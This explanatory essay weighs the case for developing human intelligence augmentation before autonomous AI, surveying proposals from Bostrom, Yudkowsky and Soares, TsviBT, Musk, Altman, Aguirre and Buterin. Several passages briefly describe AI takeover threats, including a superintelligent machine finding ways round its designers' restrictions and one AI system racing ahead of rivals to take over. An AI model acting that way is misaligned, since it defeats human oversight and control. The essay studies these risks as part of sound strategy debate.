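# Developing human augmentation before autonomous AI: the case, the evidence and the means

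## What would it mean to develop human augmentation before autonomous AI?

Differential technology development is a strategy for reducing the risks of new technology by developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Some researchers and funders would apply it to AI. They think the world would be safer if human augmentation made large advances before autonomous agents reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which AI matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Human augmentation is any technology that improves a person's ability to think, judge or act while leaving the decisions to that person. A drug that sharpens memory, a brain implant or a program that forecasts the results of a policy would count. An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without anyone approving each one.

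### Bostrom's definition and its ambiguities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity could destroy itself or its future, but the practice is older. Anders Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the earliest case may be the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who taught threatened cities how to defend against sieges in the hope of making aggressive war impractical.

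Bostrom argues that somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, because no ban is fully effective in a world of many independent powers. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but with tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. Governments and funders can still influence how fast each line of research moves and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom therefore recommends "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology this means developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear early and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

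Bostrom's 2002 paper lists augmentation, along with information technology and surveillance, among the technologies that reduce many risks at once, since it could make people smarter individually and collectively. But he also wants superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which the world has nanotechnological weapons and no defence against them. The main exception he allows is that it might be important for superintelligence to come from uploading, which means copying human brains into software, rather than from artificial intelligence. So this founding text does not settle whether people or machines should become smarter first.

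In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered the objection that steering is futile because every feasible technology eventually gets built. He argued that even if a technology is certain to arrive, it still matters when, by whom and in what circumstances it is developed. *Differential technological development*, a short digest of these writings, quotes his answer at length. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, lists slowing machine superintelligence and slowing cognitive enhancement as policies for debate alongside the principle of differential technological development. Enhancement is therefore not necessarily something to accelerate. Later writers extended the idea beyond technology. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis distinguishes "differential intellectual progress", which includes philosophy and other ideas, from "differential progress",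 which also includes political change such as the spread of democracy.

Michael Nielsen (2024) went through Bostrom's paragraphs one at a time in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* and found the definition much harder to apply than it looks. People often shorten it to "defence before offence", then disagree about which technologies are defensive. Nielsen reports hearing some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive, since they might put humans on a more equal footing with future AI, and others call them obviously offensive, since they might let a company or government influence what people think. A missile shield looks defensive, but it also lets the country behind it strike first with less fear of retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side.

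Judgments about which technologies are protective also change with people's current fears. Bostrom counted early superintelligence as protective when many people feared nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few would do so now. Nielsen also objects to Bostrom's quick dismissal of bans. He compares bans to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He points out that the whole approach assumes that the solution to the problems technology causes is more technology, which gives power to the people who build it.

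Some technologies plainly reduce risk, such as flame-retardant building materials. But Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for long-run bets on new technologies, where it is hardest to judge whether the effect will be good or bad. For these, Nielsen advises people to keep re-evaluating each line of work and to get independent opinions. He thinks much depends, for brain interfaces, on choices made during development, such as who owns the device, how secure it is and whether open-source versions exist. If he is right, "augmentation" is too broad a label for deciding what to fund, and funders have to judge particular designs.

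The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* raises a related doubt. It defines this balance as the cost of an attack divided by the cost of defending against it. Suppose country A must spend three times as much to attack B as B spends on defence (3:1), while B can attack A for a sixth of what A spends on defence (1:6). Multiplying the two ratios gives 1:2, which favours attack overall. If A builds walls that bring the second ratio to 1:1, the product becomes 3:1, which favours defence. But the walls also stop disease from crossing the border, so a third country with biological weapons no longer has to fear that an epidemic it starts in A will spread back home. The walls therefore make war between A and B less likely but a biological attack on A more likely. Augmentation could backfire in the same way if sharper analysts in one country protected it against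 dangerous AI but alarmed its rivals into building more.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

A more usable scheme comes from Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*. They define the approach by relative timing: find technologies that reduce the risk from other technologies, and get them to arrive earlier in relation to the risky ones. (The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), gave the idea a new name and kept the substance.) In a summary for general readers, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they sort the risk-reducing technologies by how they work:

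- A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. Equipment that captures carbon at a fossil-fuel power station is an example.
- A defensive technology lowers the risk and leaves the risky technology as it was. Sandberg, who is one of the co-authors, gives the seat belt as an example, though one could argue that a belt modifies the car.
- A substitute technology supplies much the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

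Augmentation could play all of these roles for AI. It would serve as a safety technology if more capable researchers found better methods of alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. Augmentation's contribution would be indirect, because the alignment method itself would be the safety technology. As a defensive technology, augmentation would make people harder to deceive or harm without changing the AI system, for example by giving officials better forecasts of an attack. As a substitute, it would provide the discoveries, designs and plans that people want from autonomous agents, and so weaken the reason for building them.

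There are reasons for caution about each of these possibilities. Sandberg argues that protective technologies work best when they act directly on the problem, and that general-purpose technologies with long chains of effects are the hardest to judge in advance. Intelligence is about as general-purpose as anything could be, and he lists human enhancement among the technologies whose net value people still deeply contest. On the defensive role, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defences alone, since they would have to be good enough in every domain where AI could help someone do catastrophic harm. The substitute role is perhaps the most demanding, because the substitute has to appeal to people who would otherwise buy or build agents.

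Augmentation might also increase risk, since cleverer people could build dangerous AI sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025), an advocate of amplifying human intelligence, expects it to reduce risk but treats the question as open and asks readers for counterarguments.

### Three families of augmentation

Biological augmentation changes the body or the genome. It ranges from drugs and medical treatments to reprogenetics, technology that lets parents choose or change parts of their future child's genome. A list of projects for funders, *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, favours reprogenetics as quite likely to work and worth having anyway to prevent disease. It also lists a large drawback, that only future children can benefit.

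Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or both. Whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software, usually comes up alongside them, but it is harder to classify as augmentation. A copy that thinks at machine speed and acts by itself might be a person with a new body or another autonomous system, and the case for developing it before AI depends on which view one takes.

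Decision support is software that informs, forecasts or advises while a person makes the choice. Examples include a program that marks a suspicious shadow on an X-ray and a chatbot that a minister asks for the best objections to a plan. The software is meant to improve the decision without changing the user's own intelligence.

The size of the gain matters a great deal for the biological and brain-interface families. Intelligence amplification is augmentation that raises a person's ability to solve problems limited by thinking, and strong amplification means a gain of about 30 to 50 IQ points or more. IQ tests set 15 points as one standard deviation, so a gain of 30 would carry an average person past roughly 97 or 98 per cent of the population. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues that the hard part of even weak amplification is having good reason to believe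 that a method raises general intelligence at all, and that anyone who has such a method can probably develop it into a strong one. Estimates of what the strong methods could achieve are still loose, and *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes its summary table as "made-up numbers".

### Advising and acting

Unlike an implant or a gene variant, software can act without its user, so the boundary between augmentation and autonomous AI falls within the decision-support family. A system counts as augmentation if a person decides whether to act on its output before it affects the world. A navigation app that proposes a route meets this criterion, but a car that drives the route by itself does not.

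Coding assistants show how small the difference between decision support and an autonomous agent can be. An assistant that suggests the next few lines, which the programmer accepts or deletes, is decision support. If the same assistant is allowed to run its code, read the error messages and rewrite the code until the tests pass, it is an autonomous agent. The underlying model may be identical, with only a setting changed. An assistant that asks before every command falls between the two. The programmer formally decides each time, but has little real control after approving hundreds of commands without reading them. The distinction is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, which depends on how many steps the assistant takes between approvals, whether the person understands what they are approving, and whether they can undo it.

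A better language model improves both AI advisers and autonomous agents, which is a problem for anyone who wants augmentation first. Work on better drugs or implants does little directly to improve agents.

### Sooner, later, or only a different gap

Autonomous agents of a kind already exist. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that agents complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour on largely software tasks, and it has grown rapidly since. By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The open question is therefore whether strong augmentation or AGI-level agents will come first.

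"Augmentation first" can mean making augmentation arrive sooner, making agents arrive later, or changing only the gap between them. People who agree on the slogan may disagree about all three aims. Augmentation's arrival should be dated from when augmented people are at work, since an embryo that parents select in 2027 will not be a researcher until about 2050. To illustrate how the aims differ, suppose, with invented dates, that augmented people would be at work in 2045 and AGI-level agents would arrive in 2035.

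| Change | Augmented people at work | AGI-level agents | Lead of augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2045 | 2035 | −10 years |
| Augmentation sooner | 2033 | 2035 | +2 years |
| Agents later | 2045 | 2047 | +2 years |
| Both sooner, augmentation by more | 2031 | 2033 | +2 years |

Each intervention gives augmentation the same two-year lead, but the results are very different. Delaying agents gives alignment research and treaties twelve years, which are useful even if augmentation fails. Bringing both dates forward loses two years, and if augmentation then disappoints, the effort has only hastened the danger. Decision support carries this risk more than the other families do, for the reason just given. Speeding up all technology equally does not change the lead. The researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Differential technological development*, makes the general point that if the world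 of 1800 were replaced with that of 1900, the same things would happen in the long run, a hundred years sooner.

The aims also differ in how many people have to agree. Sandberg notes that a single willing funder can start a project to speed up a protective technology, even if every other funder wrongly turns it down. Holding back a dangerous technology requires nearly everyone to agree, because one developer who underestimates the risk can go ahead alone. Convergence Analysis tentatively adds that speeding up good things provokes less resistance than cutting funds or restricting knowledge. For both reasons, it is easier to start with augmentation than with delay, although in the example above augmentation would have to arrive twelve years early to gain its two-year lead.

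## Who wants this order, and what exactly do they propose?

Five proposals would strengthen people relative to autonomous AI, and they differ most in what they would do to AI development. Some supporters want an international halt to it first, while others are building AI and brain implants at the same time.

| Plan | What speeds up | What slows down | Means | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt AI, then enhance people | Genetic and other ways of raising intelligence | All work towards superintelligence | Treaty, chip controls, research ban; money for biotechnology | Enhanced researchers solve alignment or find another way out |
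| Merge with AI | Brain-computer interfaces | Nothing | Private companies, with medical products first | People and AI linked closely enough to share a future |
| Build tools, not agents | AI under human control | AGI and superintelligence | Limits on computing power, liability, regulation | AI stays a tool unless humanity decides otherwise |
| Defensive acceleration | Vaccines, clean air, secure software, shared fact-checking, brain interfaces | AI, if milder measures fail | Open-source development, liability, an emergency cut in computing power | No single power dominates, and people keep a part in advanced thinking |
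| Better collective reasoning | AI that helps people forecast, argue and negotiate | Nothing, as a condition | Grants, fellowships, new organisations | Institutions that handle AI more wisely |

### A halt, followed by enhancement

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so their plan begins with a worldwide shutdown. In the book's online resources for Chapter 13, they call for limits on how many advanced AI chips individuals can own, a ban on research that would bring superintelligence closer, and a treaty, which they have drafted. They do not expect such a monitoring regime to last forever, so something has to make it safe to end.

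Yudkowsky and Soares's favoured non-AI strategy is human enhancement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, also in the book's online material, they imagine a large number of researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, working on alignment for years or decades. The researchers would start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a carefully designed institution, because a group charged with creating superintelligence might be tempted to seize power. The plan still ends in superintelligence, but one that people have designed and understood. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether this would work, and they want other non-AI strategies explored too. They add that people who dislike enhancement can support the shutdown and argue about the rest later.

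For now they mostly want to make introductions. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* invites funders, biotechnologists and policymakers to get in touch. Its reading list has far more on changing the genomes of future children than on altering adult brains.

The researcher who writes as TsviBT spent about a decade on alignment, much of it at MIRI, before moving to intelligence amplification. TsviBT's *New cause area* (2026) calls a pause the top priority but says that "in the long run, you still need an out". An *FAQ* from the same year, on whether AGI will arrive too soon for reprogenetics to help, compares a pause without a long-term way out to bailing water out of a boat without patching the hull. If there is only one such way out, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

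TsviBT prefers reprogenetics to enhancing adults because billions of living people provide evidence about which genes matter, while nobody has a clearly workable method for adults. TsviBT would still probably join an adult programme if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project. TsviBT also leaves the end state more open than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Enhanced people might align AGI, keep a stronger ban in force, or raise human intelligence so far that nobody needs AGI.

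The computer scientist Wei Dai also prefers a pause with enhancement. Without a pause, Dai would look to AI for good strategic advice, though it is unclear how people would check that advice or persuade leaders to follow it.

The length of the halt is a serious difficulty for all of them. TsviBT thinks an enhanced child could begin to contribute at age 15 to 20. If the research then takes another decade or two, the halt would have to last about 25 to 40 years after the first births, and the technology for strong amplification isn't ready yet, so those births are still some way off.

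### Merging with AI

Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes brain implants, so far for people with paralysis. In August 2024 Musk said its long-term aim was to improve "symbiosis" between people and AI by exchanging information faster. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he estimated that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. For an AI system that can communicate at terabits per second, he said, this would be "like talking to a tree". He thought implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years.

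The company would repair nerve damage first. Once thousands of people had used the device for years at minimal risk, it could offer augmentation to healthy people, although Musk hopes to give patients faster-than-normal communication before then. He suggests that humans might remain useful as a "source of will". In his view, the thinking part of the brain already works largely to satisfy more primitive drives, and AI would become another layer doing the same. In an earlier interview, reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he also gave a political reason, that a "democratization of intelligence" would prevent a monopoly. His plan does not slow AI, which he is developing himself through xAI, the maker of the Grok models.

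The argument works only if communication is what holds people back. Musk's figure is weak evidence for this, because it counts only what people express and averages over hours when they are asleep or have nothing to say. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already get information into the brain quite efficiently. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain encodes those.

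Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a broader case in *The Merge* (2017). He wrote that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain interfaces would all arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". He used "merge" very loosely. He thought it had already begun with phones and social media feeds, and that it might take the form of electrodes in the brain or simply close friendship with a chatbot. He returned to the idea in June 2025, writing that "the merge happens slowly", as quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

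Altman is now also a co-founder, in a personal capacity, of Merge Labs, which is developing brain interfaces. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that the company raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, and that it will begin with medical trials but wants to make a device for as many people as possible. Alex Blania, another co-founder, considers such a device "equally important as AGI itself" because it would make AI meaningful to people. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the more commercial reason that brain interfaces will offer anyone a natural way to use AI. OpenAI also plans to help the company with AI models for science, so in this case AI comes first and helps to produce the augmentation.

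*Phase Lock*, Saturnin Pugnet's manifesto of 2 October 2026, presents merging humans with AI as a way to align it. Pugnet (2026) contrasts "alignment-by-control", which constrains a system from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which connects it directly to human values and intentions. Pugnet expects control to work for a few more years and only integration to last. Brain interfaces would widen communication, let designers use the brain as a model for AI and supply brain signals as training data. Pugnet argues that people have to settle the terms of integration during a short "Phase Lock Window", before AI becomes too powerful to steer.

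Two of those three uses change the AI rather than the person, and could make AI more capable as well as better aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares have a related worry about brain research in general, that AI developers might benefit from half-understood findings about how the brain represents thoughts before biologists could finish the work. Pugnet's plan would deliberately give developers those findings.

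### Tools in place of agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would stop AGI without changing people. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes the danger as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. "Tool AI" could be very capable as long as it did not combine all three at superhuman levels and stayed under human control. His plan would augment people through large-scale decision support for doctors, scientists, teachers and governments.

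He proposes four measures:

- Developers would have to account for the computing power that they use to train and run AI.
- Governments would put hard caps on both uses, and security features built into AI chips would help to enforce them.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even without proof of negligence, while safer designs would get legal protection.
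- Regulation would become stricter as the risk rose.

Aguirre allows that humanity may eventually build more independent systems, but only after it has deliberately decided together to do so and understands much better how to do it safely.

Aguirre agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on blocking superintelligence, but his plan could still clash with theirs. He cites existing limits on the bioengineering of humans as evidence that humanity can refuse a technology, and reprogenetics would require relaxing some of those limits.

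Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has a similar aim but relies more on a research programme. His "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and in 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Bengio also hopes to use such a system to check agents' planned actions, so his plan does not depend on there being no agents.

### Defensive acceleration

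In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published an essay responding to "effective accelerationism", a movement for faster technological progress in general. His alternative is "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, describes it as a synthesis of ideas that people usually think are in tension. d/acc adopts the principle of differential technology development and adds the political condition that protection should not require handing control to a central authority.

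Most of the technologies are fairly ordinary. A follow-up essay, which ChainCatcher published in translation, lists open-source vaccines, more attention to healthy indoor air, prediction markets, and Community Notes as examples of progress. Community Notes lets users of a social network add context to misleading posts. The essay also mentions cryptography that lets people prove facts about their identity without revealing everything else.

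Buterin goes further on superintelligence, where his position is close to Musk's. He wants people to cooperate with computers much more deeply, with brain-computer interfaces as a natural first step. These could cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds and reduce the mental effort of having a computer find facts or carry out a plan. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and eventually uploading. But people disagree about whether such interfaces are defensive, and a device that one company controls would fail Buterin's own test.

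Fast AI progress could undermine decentralisation. One worry in Buterin's interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, is that one AI system might find an improvement, use it to find all the others before anyone else, and take over. A world of many roughly equal AI systems would then be unstable. In the follow-up essay, Buterin was willing to slow AI progress. He would start with legal liability and, if that proved too weak, would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

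### Better collective reasoning

A smaller group wants to use AI to improve how societies think. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2025 for speeding up particular AI applications, such as tools that help people judge evidence, forecast and reach agreements. That year, the Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations, ran a fellowship for people building AI tools for human reasoning.

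This plan is the easiest to start because it needs neither a treaty nor surgery. It is also the most exposed to the problem that better models improve agents too. Its supporters try to reduce that problem by working on uses that companies would otherwise neglect. They don't require a halt.

### Those who would choose another order

If AI can be aligned directly, there is little reason to enhance people first. In a reply to TsviBT's 2026 post, Riccardo Zucco proposes making safe AI the priority, then using it to develop human enhancement faster and more safely. Zucco would still put some money into amplification as a hedge. TsviBT answers that alignment is not remotely on track to be solved in time and that adding resources barely helps at present.

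Many AI researchers hope to use AI to do the alignment work. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system able to solve a problem that the best human researchers cannot would already be dangerous, and that people could not check its solution. Their case for enhancement therefore depends on their pessimism about alignment being justified.

Others doubt that enhancement could matter in time. *We have to Upgrade*, an online post from early 2023, argued for brain interfaces as a neglected form of AI safety, and several readers disagreed. One expected human-AI "cyborgs" to keep up with AGI for weeks or months at most, because the AI part would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same. On that view, enhancement can help only by improving early decisions. The same reader thought human thinking speed limited people more than communication did, and a well-disposed AGI could quickly develop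 whole brain emulation anyway.

Merging also faces a moral objection. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that Altman's good outcome would itself mean the extinction of the human species. Whether it would depends on how much of a person must remain unchanged to still count as human, and Altman uses "merge" too loosely to settle that.

### With AI stopped or with AI running

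Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They argue that even if simpler AI helped medicine produce people well beyond Einstein's level, those people probably couldn't solve alignment under the time pressure of a race. They compare augmenting humans to keep pace with AI to building cyborg horses with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. A mechanical horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but it would not be built before the car.

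Supporters of merging start from the opposite assumption. Altman wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that the necessary limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. It expects society to accept the risk instead, and therefore hopes that people and machines fuse faster. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222* introduces Trent McConaghy's "bci/acc", a proposal to accelerate brain interfaces so that people can compete with superintelligence.

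But those who accept that AI will continue still need time. *We have to Upgrade* guessed that upgrading people would take about 15 years and that humans would lose control of AI in about six, which leaves a gap of nine years. It hoped that AI would speed up the science and that something would slow the loss of control. One reader, who had left a neuroscience doctorate aimed at enhancing intelligence to work on AI safety, thought that a delay of about 20 years was necessary and that the same effort would do more to lengthen the delay than to shorten the research. These are guesses by individuals, but on either estimate merging also requires AI to slow down, unless AI can speed up work on the implants enough to close the gap.

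## How could smarter people reduce the danger from AI?

Advocates of augmentation give several reasons why it would make AI less dangerous, and these depend on different facts. One is that smarter researchers might solve alignment, even if politicians kept ignoring the problem. Another is that smarter voters might demand a ban, which they could do even if alignment turned out to be impossible. Nearly all of this is argument, because nobody has yet achieved strong amplification and observed what its recipients do.

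Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed how cognitive enhancement could both increase and reduce the danger from AI. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, enhancement increases the danger because it is itself a path to superintelligence, and reduces it by preparing people for the control problem of keeping a superintelligent machine from taking over. Designers could either restrict what the machine can do or choose its values. Bostrom considers restrictions unreliable because the machine would probably find ways of acting on the world that its designers had missed. The designers therefore have to choose its values, which raises moral as well as technical questions, and smarter people would have a better chance of getting that right.

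### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, make an argument for enhancement that does not depend on any particular mechanism. They argue that much of the opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are. They cite a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Of the customers with reliable service, about 60 per cent preferred to keep it and only 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent wanted to keep it and 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable one.

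The test is to ask someone who thinks that raising human intelligence by some amount would make things worse overall whether lowering it by the same amount would too. Most people would say yes. They then hold that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a change in either direction makes things worse. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if humanity were already at one. Someone who rejects both changes must therefore explain why the present level is best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

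Sometimes people can explain it. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes and buildings would no longer fit. For intelligence, Bostrom and Ord consider four possible explanations and reject them all:

- Evolution might have found the best level, but it selected for having descendants, at a time when food was scarce and a larger brain was expensive to run.
- The change might be disruptive, but the disruption would happen once and the benefit would last.
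- The risk might be too great, but smarter people might also protect humanity from pandemics and from threats that nobody understands yet.
- Morality might only require helping people who will exist anyway, but those people would benefit too from a more capable younger generation.

Clarke (2016) argues that they overlooked another way to meet the burden of proof and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

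A second thought experiment deals with disruption and risk together. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would raise everyone's intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence is about to rise above its old level. Hardly anyone would put the poison back, but people who would leave it out are accepting the same result that enhancement would have produced without the poison.

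TsviBT applies the test to existential risk by arguing that making people less smart would not reduce the risk, that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, and that making people smarter would therefore probably reduce the risk. The argument is not meant as a proof, and its first step is much less obvious for AI than for human life as a whole. A less intelligent humanity would have worse medicine, but it might never build AGI. Someone who thinks lower intelligence would be safer for this reason passes the test, because they are not claiming that the present level is the safest.

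The test is also less decisive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. The two inequalities show only that there is a local optimum somewhere between x₀ − d and x₀ + d. That is an unlikely coincidence when d is small, but not when d is 30 to 50 IQ points.

TsviBT gives a possible answer to the test in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which lists ways that amplification might backfire. Whatever ability society has to regulate dangerous technology is adapted to people as they are now, and a fast change in them could break it. This is a version of the argument from disruption. The reply that disruption happens only once is less reassuring if the disruption could include losing control of AI.

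So the test is a good reason to distrust a vague feeling that smarter people would be dangerous, but whether they would make AI safer depends on what they would do.

### Insight for alignment

TsviBT argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones do. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, it is easier to build an AI that causes havoc than one that benefits people. People may also have to solve alignment at the first attempt. AI developers can learn by trial and error as long as their failures are harmless, but a mistake about the goals of a superintelligent system might kill everyone, so they have to rely on theory and foresight there. Extra brainpower should therefore help people achieve good outcomes more than it helps them cause bad ones. Yudkowsky and Soares add, on their site If Anyone Builds It,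 that smarter researchers might recognise their own blind spots.

This is plausible, but it assumes that alignment research is short of intelligence. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that the work also needs patience, humility and the habit of looking for ways a design could fail, which have less to do with IQ. The need for these traits could limit what amplification achieves. The essay alludes to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a whole job gets when one part of it speeds up. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). If hard thinking were half of alignment research and amplification made it ten times faster, the research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times faster.

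Enhanced researchers might matter more for having new ideas than for working faster. If present researchers would never have the idea that alignment needs, a person who could have it would be worth more than any speed-up. This would explain how TsviBT can think both that more money barely helps alignment and that smarter people might. TsviBT would rather put the next dollar into amplification or a global ban than into alignment research.

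A few extraordinary people would probably help alignment research more than a large number of fairly clever ones, who might do more to speed up capabilities research. Alignment researchers can't easily divide up the work, because they have to understand many known obstacles before they can tell whether a new idea is promising. Without a halt to AI development, even the extraordinary people would have to start work well before AGI arrives.

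### Human motives

Developers have to create an AI system's motives. Making the system more intelligent does not by itself improve its goals, an idea Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Enhanced people would at least start with human motives. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe people as "pre-aligned" because they share basic values and can usually follow each other's reasoning. Some very intelligent people are also very altruistic, and other people have some chance of telling who is really kind.

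But the orthogonality thesis is also a problem for human augmentation, because if intelligence doesn't improve a person's goals, a cruel person with a higher IQ is just more capable of cruelty. Riccardo Zucco, replying to TsviBT's 2026 post, worries about "unaligned" superintelligent humans who would still be tribal and emotional. Zucco wants funders to support moral enhancement as well, and perhaps to make free cognitive enhancement conditional on it, but admits it is hard to say who would define moral improvement.

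Careful selection would reduce this danger, but only for some plans. An institute can choose which enhanced adults to hire, but not who receives the enhancement if everyone has access to it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that everyone will have access, on the grounds that restricting it would be unethical and largely impractical.

Very large enhancements are harder to judge. Bostrom and Ord accept that a radical enough enhancement might turn someone into a different person, but they compare this with growing up, which we don't think is bad for children. Children, however, grow into a kind of mind we already know. Nobody has met a person much smarter than von Neumann, so we can only guess whether such a person's motives would stay recognisably human.

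Enhanced people have human motives, which makes extra intelligence safer in them than in a new machine. Those motives do not make an AI system itself safer, so enhancement only helps if society relies on the enhanced people instead of the machine or lets them design it.

### Less reason to gamble on AGI

People who want AGI often say that it will cure diseases, extend life and make goods cheap. TsviBT argues that if millions of geniuses were already doing these things, there would be less reason to take the risk, and developers would find AGI harder to justify to the public.

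David T, another reader of TsviBT's 2026 post, doubts that a shortage of clever humans motivates AI developers. He thinks they build AGI because they believe they can, and because they expect it to cost less than people, be easier to control, need less sleep and arrive much sooner. *HIA and X-risk part 2* itself attributes the appeal of the largest AI projects to money and status, and a larger number of clever humans would not remove either incentive.

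TsviBT answers that the argument is aimed at a global ban. A single company asked to stop can reply that a rival would carry on anyway, and enhancement wouldn't change that. But if governments were considering a ban, a persuasive objection would be that AI might cure cancer, and enhancement would weaken that objection. Abundance from enhancement would then help mainly by making a ban more popular. TsviBT is uncertain how large this effect would be, and would like someone to study why people are pursuing AGI and what would make them stop. Without a ban, augmentation would have to deliver visible benefits while AI companies were promising the same benefits sooner.

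TsviBT also expects abundance to make society wiser. People with more to spare could put more effort into monitoring AI developers and negotiating treaties. Very clever children might be happier at school, and less inclined to grow up wanting to upend the world by themselves. TsviBT suspects that unhappy childhoods lead some people into AGI research, but doesn't know whether this is true of 4 per cent of researchers or 40. The evidence that abundance makes society wiser is that living standards have risen for centuries while people have gained longer lives, more liberty and less war. But the same growth paid for nuclear weapons and the data centres that train AI, so I would not expect a richer society to hold back from dangerous technology for that reason alone.

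### Voters, officials and AI researchers

Better regulation might bring about a halt to AI development, so it doesn't depend on one already being in place. A small group can develop AGI even if most people would rather they didn't. TsviBT thinks majorities usually manage to restrain such groups, and would do so better if everyone were more capable. This only works if augmentation is widely available. If only a few people have it, they may escape regulation themselves.

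Smarter AI researchers might also restrain themselves. Someone who really understands exponential growth is afraid after the first thousand cases of a pandemic, while others are still calm. Most leaders of AI research don't want to die, so they might stop if they saw the danger from AI that vividly. Clever people can deceive themselves too, but TsviBT thinks this is harder when a danger feels concrete and near. A researcher who now dismisses critics as ignorant would find that difficult if most of those critics were obviously cleverer and better informed.

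Some leaders of the AI industry already see a danger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It warns that AI capabilities might grow faster than people can understand or control them, and asks the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories' companies are still building more capable systems, so understanding the danger has not been enough. They seem to lack a way for everyone to slow down together, and more intelligence might help them design one.

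Wei Dai raises a more general objection in a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Assuming an IQ of 145 for himself and applying the usual bell curve to eight billion people, Dai estimated that about 11 million have a higher IQ, then lowered the figure to between about 6 and 7.5 million after another reader objected. Almost all of these people, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not trying to do anything about AI risk. Ten years ago the reason might have been that they had never thought about AI, but that no longer explains it. Dai concludes that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and what to do about them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, amplifying intelligence would do little to improve strategic competence, which humanity most lacks, and might create harder strategic problems.

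Some of these people may be absent because they never looked closely at the arguments, and others because they looked and disagreed. Their absence is a sign of incompetence only if the danger is as great as Dai believes. Still, their absence is hard to reconcile with the idea that very intelligent people will work out the danger for themselves.

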